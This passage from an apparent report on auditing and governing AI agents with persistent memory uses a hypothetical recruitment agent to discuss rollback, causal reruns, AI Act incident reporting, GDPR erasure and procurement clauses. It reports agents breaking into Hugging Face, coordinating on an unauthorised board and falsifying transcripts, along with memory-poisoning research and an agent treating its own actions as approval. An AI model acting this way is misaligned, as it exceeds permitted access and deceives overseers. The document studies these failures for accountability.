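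The reference can also become outdated for good reasons, such as new job descriptions that ask for more experience. The first group offers a partial check, since its rate stayed at 20% throughout. A better check is to run January's snapshot on June's applicants. Suppose the old version shortlists 40 of the 200 and the current version 24, with 22 people on both lists. The versions disagree about 20 people, 18 shortlisted only by the old version and 2 only by the current one. For paired results like these, *z* is (18 − 2) / √(18 + 2), or about 3.6. This is much stronger evidence than the monthly rates provide, because both versions judged the same people.

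### Automatic, reviewed and re-approved changes

SOC 2's change criterion leaves a vendor free to approve routine details automatically and hold back reasons for rejecting people until somebody has reviewed them. A third treatment, in which the company repeats its acceptance tests, would cover changes too large for either:

| Treatment | Changes in memory | Other changes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
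| Automatic | Interview times, office locations and other details that give no reason to accept or reject anyone | Routine security patches | The software logs the change and sets an expiry date where one makes sense |
| Reviewed | Reasons for preferring candidates; new screening procedures; wider permissions; merged entries that drop a name or a condition | Adjusted scoring weights | The change waits until a named person has seen where it would apply |
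| Re-approved | Any set of entries that takes a shortlisting rate outside the agreed limit, measured against January | A new language model, new kinds of data such as video, or a new use such as promotions | The company repeats January's tests and saves a new baseline if the agent passes |

Merged entries belong in the middle row because agents in the experiments performed worse as they repeatedly rewrote their own lessons. The review workload looks manageable. If the agent writes 180 entries a month and a fifth need review, a recruiter who spends two minutes on each would need 72 minutes a month.

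The first two rows apply to one change at a time, so they cannot reveal the steady fall in the table of monthly rates. A reviewer could approve every entry for sound reasons while the combined effect grew. The company therefore needs the comparison with January regardless of how the individual entries were judged. It should also repeat the full tests at set intervals, such as every 500 entries.

Failing a repeated test gives the vendor the facts it needs to apply Article 3(23), though it does not by itself mean that a substantial modification has occurred. After such a result, a vendor would struggle to argue that compliance was unaffected.

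### Rollback and its limits

If the agent fails, the simplest remedy is to return it to an earlier snapshot, but choosing the right one can be awkward. The agent wrote the February preference as entry 148, so the snapshot of 1 May still contains it. Restoring a snapshot from the day before that entry would remove it, along with 752 later entries, most of them probably harmless and some useful. It would also delete a restriction the company added in April and restore a permission it withdrew in March.

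The company could instead remove only the suspect entries and the rules and procedures the agent derived from them. Without a log of which entries the agent used to derive each rule or procedure, the company cannot know whether it has removed them all.

Neither method changes what the agent has already done. Ding and colleagues include outside effects, such as a half-completed purchase, in what an agent's operator must account for, and argue that each must remain traceable to the stored state that authorised it. In the recruitment case, the outside effects are rejections. If the second group's rate had stayed at 20% from February to June, the agent would have shortlisted 200 of its members. It shortlisted 152 as the rate fell steadily to 12%, so about 48 people missed a place.

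The company cannot tell from these totals who the 48 are. It would have to review all 848 rejected applicants from the group again, which would take about 70 hours at five minutes each. If its records show that the agent retrieved a suspect entry for only 90 of them, recruiters could review those 90 first and finish them in a day, though some of the posts will already be filled.

A restored snapshot also needs testing before the company relies on it. If the supplier has released a new version of the model since January, the old memory will run on a model that nobody has tested it with, and the agent may behave differently from how it did in either January or June.

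## After an incident, how can the cause and the responsible party be found?

Restoring an old snapshot may stop the harm, but it does not show what caused it. An investigator has to find out what made the agent act as it did and, separately, who is responsible. For example, a sentence in the recruitment agent's memory might have caused it to reject a candidate, but the responsible party can only be a person or a company.

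### Candidate causes

Take applicant 0417, whom the agent rejected on 14 May with one manager's February preference (entry 148) in front of it. The entry is an obvious suspect, but an investigator should first list everything else that could have produced the same result:

| Candidate | How it might have caused the rejection | What to change in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier revised the model in April | Use the earlier version |
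| Instructions | Somebody edited the agent's instruction file | Restore January's instructions |
| Memory entry | The agent applied manager A's preference to manager B's vacancy | Remove the entry |
| Tool | A database search returned the wrong employment dates | Supply the right dates |
| Another agent | An agent that summarises CVs left out a relevant job | Supply the full CV |
| User | Manager B's form asked for "no gaps" | Delete the phrase |

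Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information the agent had at the time. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out something, though the researchers use the term without assuming that agents think as people do. These errors come last in the chain, and system and contextual factors help to explain them. In the May case, the agent treated one manager's preference as a general rule because the vendor's software had stored the preference without a limit and another manager opened a similar vacancy.

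The same researchers say an investigation needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The logs should include everything the model received, which would cover the entries retrieved on 14 May. But they list stored data only as something a tool holds. A company that followed the list could still lack a copy of the whole memory and the history of each entry, both of which the tests below require.

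An investigation can also fail because the records it needs were deleted too soon. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set a default retention period and extend it when an incident needs study. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days. With a 30-day period, the record of how the February entry arose would have been deleted in early March, two months before the May rejection.

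### Why reading the log is not enough

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable it can be to infer a cause from logs. It tests three published methods for doing so on 64 failures in which teams of agents included prohibited data in their reports because a document in their shared memory looked like genuine company policy. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous.

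A company that trusted the first method would retrain its model, and the fault would return because the document was still there. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns of the same mistake, where operators retrain a model when they need to quarantine a memory. Ahad and colleagues wrote the documents to look legitimate, so ordinary failures may be easier to diagnose, although the February entry also looked legitimate because it was a legitimate entry.

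Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) explain in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. For example, entry 148 may appear in the log for every analyst application that day, including the successful ones. They argue that anyone who blames part of an agent's history should restore the agent to the moment in question, change only that part, and run it again.

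### Testing one memory entry

For applicant 0417, the test could run like this:

1. Copy the memory, instructions, settings and recorded tool results of 14 May into a test environment.
2. Let the agent read its memory but not write to it, so that one run cannot influence the next.
3. Run the decision 50 times with the memory unchanged.
4. Remove entry 148 and run it 50 more times.
5. Put an irrelevant sentence of the same length in its place and repeat, in case the amount of text matters more than its meaning.
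6. Restore the entry, add a label that limits it to manager A's vacancies, and repeat.

Suppose the results are these:

| Memory used | Runs in which the agent shortlists 0417 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 of 50 |
| Without entry 148 | 35 of 50 |
| Irrelevant sentence instead | 34 of 50 |
| Entry 148 with manager A's label | 33 of 50 |

Removing entry 148 raises the shortlisting rate by 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33 to 67. The irrelevant sentence has nearly the same effect as removal, so the entry's meaning mattered. The labelled version shows that the agent would mostly have disregarded the preference if it had known whose it was. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, calls this kind of error a scope failure.

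None of this proves that the entry caused the one rejection that actually happened, because the agent also rejects 0417 in 30% of runs without it. The rates do put a lower bound on the chance. With the entry, the agent rejects the applicant in 80% of runs. Without it, the figure is 30%. At least 50 of every 80 rejections therefore depend on the entry:

(0.80 − 0.30) / 0.80 = 62.5%

With only 50 runs of each version, the 95% interval for that figure is about 41% to 76%. Because this includes values below half, the figure may not be enough for a court that asks whether something was more likely than not. If the same rates held over 200 runs of each, the lower end would rise to about 53%. An investigator who expects a legal dispute should do the extra runs.

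A single pair of runs is even weaker evidence. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) counts harm as memory-induced when a run with memory is unsafe and a run without it is safe. This test is reasonable for sorting thousands of cases, but at the rates above, one pair would point to the memory only 56% of the time.

### When several entries have the same effect

Removing one entry reveals little if another does the same work. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, measured this with deliberately planted entries. For each entry *m* that the agent retrieved, they calculated

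influence(*m*) = harm with *m* − harm after removing *m* and rerunning

They combined this influence score with a second score, which rises when an entry contradicts similar entries. In a question-answering test, the planted entries led GPT-4o to give the attacker's answer 70% of the time. Deleting the entries with the worst influence scores cut this to 32%, and using both scores to choose which entries to delete cut it to zero. Deleting the same number of entries at random did not help.

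The method worked when planted entries made up a fifth of the memory. At a quarter, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time after the clean-up, because the planted entries now supported one another. (The paper inconsistently reports both 10% and zero for another model, DeepSeek, at the same one-fifth share.) The same failure could occur in the recruitment agent without an attacker. If several managers dislike career breaks, their preferences will match, and the contradiction score will not flag them.

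An investigator can remove memory entries in groups, rather than one at a time, and divide the effect among them. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this for the steps of an agent's run using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each item's contribution over every combination of the others. In an artificial case where a failure occurred only if two steps both went wrong, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91. Testing the steps one at a time attributed nearly the whole failure to each. Shah has checked the method only on artificial cases with known answers. Ten retrieved entries have 1,024 combinations, and running each 50 times would take 51,200 runs, so in practice an investigator tests a sample of them.

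Simple removal can still work well. Ahad and colleagues removed entries one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most, and took a majority vote over repeated runs. They found the responsible entry in 21 of 24 cases and raised no false alarms in 14 clean cases. In the three cases they missed, one model kept producing the prohibited data even without the entry.

### How faithful the rerun has to be

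Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored copies of 24 saved states of a test environment and let a fixed program, with no language model, continue from each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. An investigator should therefore compare a rerun with the original record, since copies that agree with each other can all be wrong. The final task results never differed, and the experiment does not show whether such discrepancies would change a real agent's decisions.

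Whether a replay matches the original run also depends on what is compared. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded actions of 71 failed agent runs in an old version of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the original in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random numbers before each step raised this to 68. Most of the difference was in the printed text. When they compared only the database and the test results, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets.

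For the recruitment agent, the ranking and the recorded decision matter more than the wording of an explanation. The investigator could rerun all 70 applications for the May vacancy with the memory unchanged and check whether the agent usually picks much the same 14 people. If it doesn't, something is missing from the snapshot, and the comparison of runs with and without entry 148 may not apply to what happened in May.

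### From one rejection to the June gap

The company also wants to know why the agent shortlisted only 24 people from the second group in June, when January's snapshot would have shortlisted 40 of the same applicants. Suppose removing every entry about career breaks, and every procedure built on them, raises the figure to 34 on average. Those entries and procedures then account for ten of the 16 missing places. The other six must have another cause, perhaps other preferences or a change in the model.

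An investigator can test what the agent is reacting to by submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for one detail, such as a one-year career break. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* uses 3,776 scenarios in which only a personal attribute such as age or religion changes. The researchers fed prejudiced remarks into the memories of six models over 100 interactions and tested the models every 20 interactions, with memory writing switched off during the tests. Bias grew over time and spread to subjects the remarks had not mentioned. An investigator who tests only for career breaks could therefore miss related effects, such as bias about age.

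Removing an entry on 14 May shows only its effect on that day. Later entries may derive from it, so to find out what would have happened if the agent had never written it, the investigator would have to replay everything since 3 February. *MemTrace* (2026) notes that this can mean hundreds of interactions. The replay seems worth doing only when the compensation at stake is large.

The company also needs to know which stage to repair. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) replaces first retrieval, and then the whole context that the model receives, with an ideal version and checks when the error disappears. If ideal retrieval fixes the May decision, the agent stored a sound entry but fetched it for the wrong vacancy. The results indicate the likely stage but do not divide blame exactly.

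A false permission requires a different search. Suppose the agent's memory contains a permission to reject people without asking a recruiter, and nobody remembers granting it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) replays the memory saved after each update and checks it against a ledger of what people authorised to find the first lasting mismatch. In tests where the agents' own actions went back into memory, 271 of 280 failures occurred because the agent had read its own earlier action as approval.

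### What investigators established in three real incidents

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a political claim in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Ezell and colleagues describe this as the simplest kind of case, with one edited instruction and an obvious change in behaviour, although the public account is based on the company's own statement.

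A month earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to its own system but offered only a hypothesis about the cause. Several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback and memory, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

The third incident was far larger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated communicated through an unauthorised message board, and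 that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. The board held information that no single agent's memory contained, so an investigator who examined only one agent could have missed why it joined.

The investigators could not establish how training had produced this behaviour, because that question was outside the agreed scope. They also had no access to the main model involved. They could not rerun an agent without the message board to see what it would have done, so their account of the causes rests on transcripts and messages.

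Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and most transcripts were missing some activity. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material and could not rule out that these agents misled them. The findings about what happened are still well supported, because the investigators could trace messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

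### From cause to responsibility

Several parties contributed to the rejection of applicant 0417. Manager A made a remark, the vendor's software stored it without a limit, the company let the agent use it for other managers, and recruiter C confirmed the result. If any of them had acted differently, the applicant might have been interviewed. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that runs from the user through the agent and its tools to outside services. They consider tracing it across several agents a largely open problem.

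It is more useful to ask who had both a duty to prevent the harm and the means to do so. If the rerun with the label shows that the agent mostly ignores the preference once it knows whose it is, the vendor could have prevented the rejection by storing a name with the preference. The company could have noticed the wider pattern by comparing shortlisting rates each month. Manager A could have done little, since nobody had said that a remark about one vacancy might affect another.

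### Reporting a serious incident under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. For recruitment systems, the duty starts on 2 December 2027. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the recruitment agent could count as such a breach.

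The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits run from the day it becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

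These time limits are short for a causal investigation. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry into an incident like the one at Hugging Face could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But the vendor may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It should not wait for its 200 reruns, because it needs only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link to report. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell first the provider and then the authorities.

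Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, but it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A vendor would probably breach this if, without first informing the authorities, it deleted entry 148 from the live agent to see whether the shortlists improved. It would probably also breach this if it tested the live agent with memory writing switched on and the new entries obscured the old ones.

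It is less clear that the agent's ordinary memory writes breach the rule, because they are not part of an investigation, but they do the same damage to the evidence. In the recruitment case, the nightly clean-up job and a recruiter's deletion had removed entry 148 from the live memory by 20 June. Once the company or the vendor suspects a serious incident, they should save a full snapshot, stop the agent from writing to memory, switch off the clean-up job, and run every test on a copy.

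The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 still appears to be a draft. Latvia's central bank lists it as one on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which also gives the postponed dates. The draft covers how to assess causality and when a provider counts as aware of an incident. It would be a good place to state that preserving evidence includes preserving the agent's memory.

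### The revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. Nannini and colleagues include it among the laws that providers of agents must follow alongside the AI Act. The directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

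The directive will seldom help a rejected applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, discrimination alone does not trigger liability, so applicant 0417 would normally rely on anti-discrimination law. The directive matters more in cases such as a home health agent causing an overdose by using a patient's old dose from its memory.

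Three parts of it bear on memory:

- **Continued learning.** When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after release. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, which would often include the memory system of a hosted agent.
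- **Disclosure.** If claimants present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Presumptions.** A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

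A vendor would take a risk by not keeping memory logs so that a court could not order it to disclose them. The patient could still argue that the agent is too complex for an outsider to examine, and the vendor would have no snapshot to show that the patient would have received the same dose without the old entry.

### When the recruiter gets the blame

In the log for 14 May, the only person listed beside "approval" is recruiter C, at 10:31. After an incident, the company may be tempted to blame recruiter C and investigate no further. Recruiter C would then be what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

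Recruiter C probably saw a CV, a rank of 31st out of 70, and the reason "less continuous experience than other candidates". All of this was accurate. If the screen did not show that the ranking drew on another manager's preference, recruiter C would have had to assess the application from scratch to catch the error, and the company had bought the agent to avoid that work.

If reviewers never answer for what they approve, approval becomes a formality, and the company can no longer count it as a safeguard. A recruiter who confirms 60 rejections in two minutes, for example, has not reviewed them. Even in that case, an investigator should ask who set the workload and whether the company had given recruiters the time and authority that Article 26 of the AI Act will require.

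The company can test this much as it tests a memory entry, by showing the same case to 20 other recruiters. Ten see the original screen, and ten see a screen that also displays the retrieved entries and their sources. If nine of the first ten approve the rejection and only two of the second ten do, the fault lies mainly in what the screen left out. If most of the first group overrule the agent, recruiter C is more likely to be at fault.

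The law already limits how far a vendor can shift blame in this way. The Product Liability Directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured person when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The patient who received the wrong dose could claim in full from the manufacturer even if a nurse had clicked "confirm", though national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the nurse's employer. The vendor and its business customer can agree in advance, in their contract, how to divide the cost.

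## Can the evidence be kept when personal data must be deleted?

A company can usually delete an applicant's data and still prove that its agent made a decision, when it did so and with which software. The company may no longer be able to show why the agent made that decision. Auditors want complete records that nobody can alter, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long an organisation may keep personal data and gives people a right to erasure.

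### One request and the records it affects

Suppose that on 1 June applicant 0093, one of the four people manager A rejected in February, asks the company to delete their data. Somebody else now has the job, so the company no longer needs the application for recruitment. It normally has one month to respond. A search finds the applicant in four places:

- the applicant database, which holds the CV and the rejection
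- a summary in the agent's memory: "0093 took two years off through illness; manager A declined"
- entry 148, the preference for continuous employment, whose provenance record lists the four rejections
- the activity log, which holds the full text the model received

The CV, the summary and the logged text are clearly 0093's personal data. Entry 148 is harder to classify because its wording describes manager A, who also has data protection rights, and only the provenance record connects it to 0093.

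An auditor needs that connection to trace where the preference came from. If the company deletes the connection and keeps the preference, the agent continues to apply a criterion of unknown origin. If the company deletes both, applicant 0417 loses the best evidence of why the agent rejected them on 14 May, when it had entry 148 in its context.

### The Spanish guidance

The AEPD recommends both detailed records and deletion. Its guidance calls for logs of the information an agent processes, the sources it consults and the services it uses, with enough of the configuration to repeat a decision. It also says that both memory and logs must be designed so that people can see, correct and erase their data, and restrict or object to its use.

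Several of its recommendations would limit how far 0093's data could spread:

- **Separate memories.** An organisation can divide memory by purpose, by case and by user. The AEPD leaves the degree of separation to the organisation, but treats separation by purpose as the minimum. It also recommends keeping users' own memories out of certain actions, such as final decisions. The recruitment agent could then remember how manager A likes shortlists laid out without using manager A's preferences to rank people.
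- **Retention periods.** Each category of data and each component should have its own strict period, and entries in both logs and long-term memory should expire. The guidance does not give a number of months.
- **Limited logging by shared components.** A language model that serves several purposes should record where requests came from and their type, but not their content. The content belongs in a separate log for each purpose. If the company doesn't keep that log, nobody will have the text that the model received on 14 May.
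- **Memory switched off.** An organisation should be able to disable storage for risky subtasks. The AEPD distinguishes this from a prompt that tells the agent to disregard what it has stored.

The company remains responsible because it decides why and how to use personal data. A vendor that hosts the whole agent normally acts on the company's behalf. The company chose the product, so it can't refuse 0093's request on the grounds that the product has no delete button. It also has to know which suppliers hold copies, including in their own logs or agents' memories.

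The AEPD describes its guidance as introductory. It recommends that logs contain the information essential for adequate traceability and security, which leaves each organisation to decide what is essential and defend that decision.

### Why deleted data survives

Deleting an entry from a product's visible memory may leave the same fact stored elsewhere. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and told Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, then used it in a later answer because the chat history still contained it.

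Deleted data can also remain in files on disk after the product stops showing it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, tested mem0, an open-source memory program, with six messages containing three secrets. They searched for the related memories and deleted every match. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files, partly because mem0 keeps a history of deleted text by design. That history would be useful to an auditor, but keeping it fails to meet a deletion request. According to *MemLeak* (2026), mem0's deletion also leaves image files and derived facts in place, which would matter if 0093 had sent a scanned CV.

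Summaries can also keep copies of deleted data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in 50 conversation histories. When they deleted only the original text, an attacker could still extract the code from a summary in about 20% of cases, roughly as often as with no deletion. Rewriting, removing or redacting the summaries as well cut this to zero. They tested only for exact codes, so they would have missed a paraphrase such as "long illness".

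Deletion requests in ordinary language are even harder to carry out. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems with 135 such requests. To pass, a system had to remove the right information, keep unrelated memories, remain able to learn similar facts, and resist attempts to extract what it had deleted. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests (about two), and most passed none. This is a strict standard, and a proper delete function for administrators might do better than a request typed into a chat.

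Ding and colleagues describe deletion as a cascade that has to reach summaries, search indexes, saved prompts, shared memories and learned procedures. Only 66 of the 435 works in their survey touch on forgetting. The most common approach is decay, which lowers an entry's priority over time. The right search could still find a decayed summary of 0093's illness.

The snapshot from 1 May also contains the summary, so rolling back to it in July would restore the summary unless the company reapplied every deletion it had made since.

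### Deleting what the agent derived

To find every entry derived from the personal data, the company needs a record of what was in the model's context when it wrote each entry. Auditors want the same record, so keeping it helps with both deletion and audits.

Ohrimenko built a system, DeLLM, that keeps such a record and deletes everything written with the unwanted message in view. In a test with 100 invented people, it answered only 2.5% of questions about deleted facts and all the questions about other facts. An ordinary chatbot with memory answered 96% of the questions about deleted facts. This comparison overstates DeLLM's advantage, because the chatbot was only told to forget and had no way to delete anything.

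A more informative comparison is with a program that deletes every message resembling the unwanted one. In tests on 20 of the invented people, this program could match DeLLM only by deleting so much that it answered just 26% of questions about facts it should have kept.

Deleting everything derived from a person can also destroy a lot of useful memory. Ameur and colleagues give a simple estimate. If an entry draws on *f* sources and people delete a random share *p* of all sources, then:

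chance that the entry survives ≈ (1 − *p*)^*f*

If 1% of applicants ask for deletion, entry 148, which draws on five applicants, would have about a 95% chance of surviving. A general rule the agent had merged from 100 applicants would have only a 37% chance.

In the researchers' own test, deleting 1% of conversation turns destroyed 73% of memory entries when the model had written them from whole sessions and earlier summaries, and 3.8% when it had written them from four turns at a time. Rebuilding the lost entries from the remaining conversations restored the quality of the agent's answers.

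The company could have the agent write entry 148 again from the other three rejections and the compliment. The rebuilt entry would be useful to the agent but poor evidence, because its wording might differ from what the model read on 14 May.

Tracing also has limits. If manager A later typed "nobody else with a two-year gap like that analyst", the remark would be a new source, and no record would connect it to 0093's file.

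### What each compromise costs an auditor

| Method | What the company keeps | What an auditor can no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Separate periods for memory and logs | The log, after the agent's memory of the person has gone | Why the agent decided as it did, once the log expires too |
| Pseudonyms | The sequence of events, under a code | Whose case it was, once the company destroys the list of codes |
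| One key per person | Unreadable content beside a readable record of the decision | What the CV or memory entry contained, and whether it affected the result |
| A hash in place of the content | Proof that a particular text existed | What the text was, unless somebody produces a copy |

**Separate retention periods** for the memory and the logs are the simplest option to run. The company could delete applicants' details from the agent's memory when a vacancy closes and keep the logs longer, in storage the agent can't read. The log should outlast any entry it explains, even if that means keeping it beyond the AI Act's six-month minimum. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also suggests redacting individual fields or never collecting them. Leaving health details out of the log would protect 0093, but an auditor then couldn't check whether the agent had penalised anyone for illness.

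**Pseudonyms** replace names with codes, and the company separately stores the list that links codes to names. The AEPD recommends pseudonyms for logs. An auditor can still follow one applicant through the process, and can compare groups if the log records group membership. But the data remain personal while the company can match codes to names, so the right to erasure still applies. Even destroying the list may not make the data anonymous, since an unusual career can identify someone without a name.

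Using **one key per person** to encrypt applicants' data makes it possible to delete one person's data on request by destroying their key, which leaves every copy unreadable, including those in backups. *aiAuthZ* (2026) applies a related method to logs. It clears the encrypted content of old records but keeps each decision and its hash, so an auditor can still check the hash chain. The auditor could confirm that the agent rejected someone at 10:32 but could not rerun the decision.

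Destroying an item's encryption key can leave its contents readable in text derived from it. Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, then assumed an attacker had every file and all the remaining keys. When the system had destroyed only the original item's key, the attacker recovered 67 of the secrets from summaries and facts encrypted under other keys. The researchers tested one key per item and one per period, but not one per person. Per-person keys would face a similar problem, because an entry drawn from five applicants doesn't belong to any one of them.

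The paper's own system, Linera, calculates each derived entry's key from the keys of everything the model saw when writing it. Destroying an entry's key makes all later entries derived from it unreadable, and the attacker recovered nothing. In the recruitment case, however, erasing 0093 this way would also make entry 148 unreadable, along with 0417's evidence.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the company must also destroy any master key from which software can recalculate the deleted key. The paper says that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on jurisdiction, retention policy and whether the remaining data can be linked to a person.

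**Storing a hash in place of the content** lets someone prove later that a text is the original. *Mandato* (2026) uses hashes this way for sensitive values in an agent's log. If 0093 sued and supplied a copy of the CV, the company could check whether it was the version the agent had read. The log has to contain the hash from the start, because if the chain is calculated over the full text, an auditor can't verify the chain after the text is deleted.

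Short values are easy to guess from their hashes. There are only about 29,000 possible birth dates in 80 years, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. Adding a long random number to the value before hashing prevents this if the company stores the number separately. Destroying the number later makes guessing impractical, but it also prevents anyone from checking a copy against the hash. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, prefers hashes and references to full content in permanent logs, but notes that it does not fully solve confidentiality.

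### Keeping records for legal claims

Despite the right to erasure, Article 17(3) of the GDPR allows a company to keep personal data as far as it needs them to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, or to meet a legal duty to process them. A company can therefore usually justify keeping some recruitment records until the time limit for a discrimination claim has passed. A rejected applicant generally has two months to assert a claim in Germany and five years to sue in France.

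The company has to show that it needs each kind of record. A general worry that somebody might sue would not justify keeping every CV and prompt indefinitely.

The exception also covers claims by people other than the person who asked for deletion. If 0417 has complained about the May rejection, the company has a strong argument for keeping the log of 14 May, the wording of entry 148 and its provenance, despite 0093's request. It probably doesn't need 0093's full CV or the reason for the career break. A coded note that manager A rejected four people with gaps in their employment may be enough.

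A legal claim is a much weaker justification for leaving the data in the agent's live memory, where they could affect other applicants. The company should move the evidence to a store that only its investigators and lawyers can open, then delete the summary and entry 148 from the agent. The company must also tell 0093 what it has refused to erase and why, and that 0093 can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

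## What should a buyer put in the contract, and what should an auditor test?

A contract can let a buyer inspect and copy the agent's memory, freeze that memory, retest the agent and undo its mistakes. The standards and the AI Act do not guarantee these abilities. Public buyers already ask for some of them, but their rules are mostly written for systems that change only when the supplier changes them.

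### What US federal agencies ask for

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out what federal AI contracts should contain. This memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), known as M-25-22, covers contracts that agencies put out to bid on or after 30 September 2025.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, has drafted a more detailed clause for large language models. In June, its notice *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (General Services Administration, 2026) invited comments until 3 August "before taking future action". The draft was therefore not yet binding, and a buyer should look for a later version before copying it. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Common Sense in Government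 Procurement, 2026), from a sellers' association, quotes much of the draft's wording. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, summarises the rest.

| Subject | OMB memo | GSA draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Encourages agencies to set standards for new versions, with a return to the old version if the new one fails | 30 days' notice of planned material changes; 7 days' notice after the supplier identifies a change that makes results materially worse |
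| Logs | No requirement | Logs of processing that do not show government data |
| Testing and audit access | Regular tests on data the vendor cannot see | Automated tests by the government; existing documents on request |
| Data | Terms on ownership, portability and use in training | Export in open or standard machine-readable formats, with metadata |
| Incidents | No specific requirement | A report within 72 hours; evidence kept for at least 90 days |
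| End of contract | A plan for access and transfer | Deletion of all government data, including backups and derivatives, with a written certificate |

The OMB memo's testing rule would help most with an agent that changes itself. The rule requires contracts to let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months, on data as close as possible to the real work. But if the agency ran 200 invented applications through the live recruitment agent in March, the agent might store notes on them. By June the test would no longer be new to the agent, and the invented applicants might have influenced real shortlists. The contract should provide a test copy that holds the current memory but cannot add to it.

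The memo does not mention agent memory. Its advice on returning to an earlier version would not have helped in June, because the vendor had released no new version. The memo also directs agencies to ensure that the components they need to operate and monitor a system remain available as long as necessary. An agency could use that provision to negotiate continued access to a model the supplier plans to withdraw, which might help an investigator.

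The GSA draft comes closer to covering memory. It defines a language model system to include "knowledge bases" and "retrieval mechanisms", as quoted by the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday. The definition does not name memory, but an agent's memory store fits both terms. The draft also treats nearly everything the model generates under the contract as government data, including derivative data and logs. If a federal agency used the recruitment agent, the government would own the February entry and could export it.

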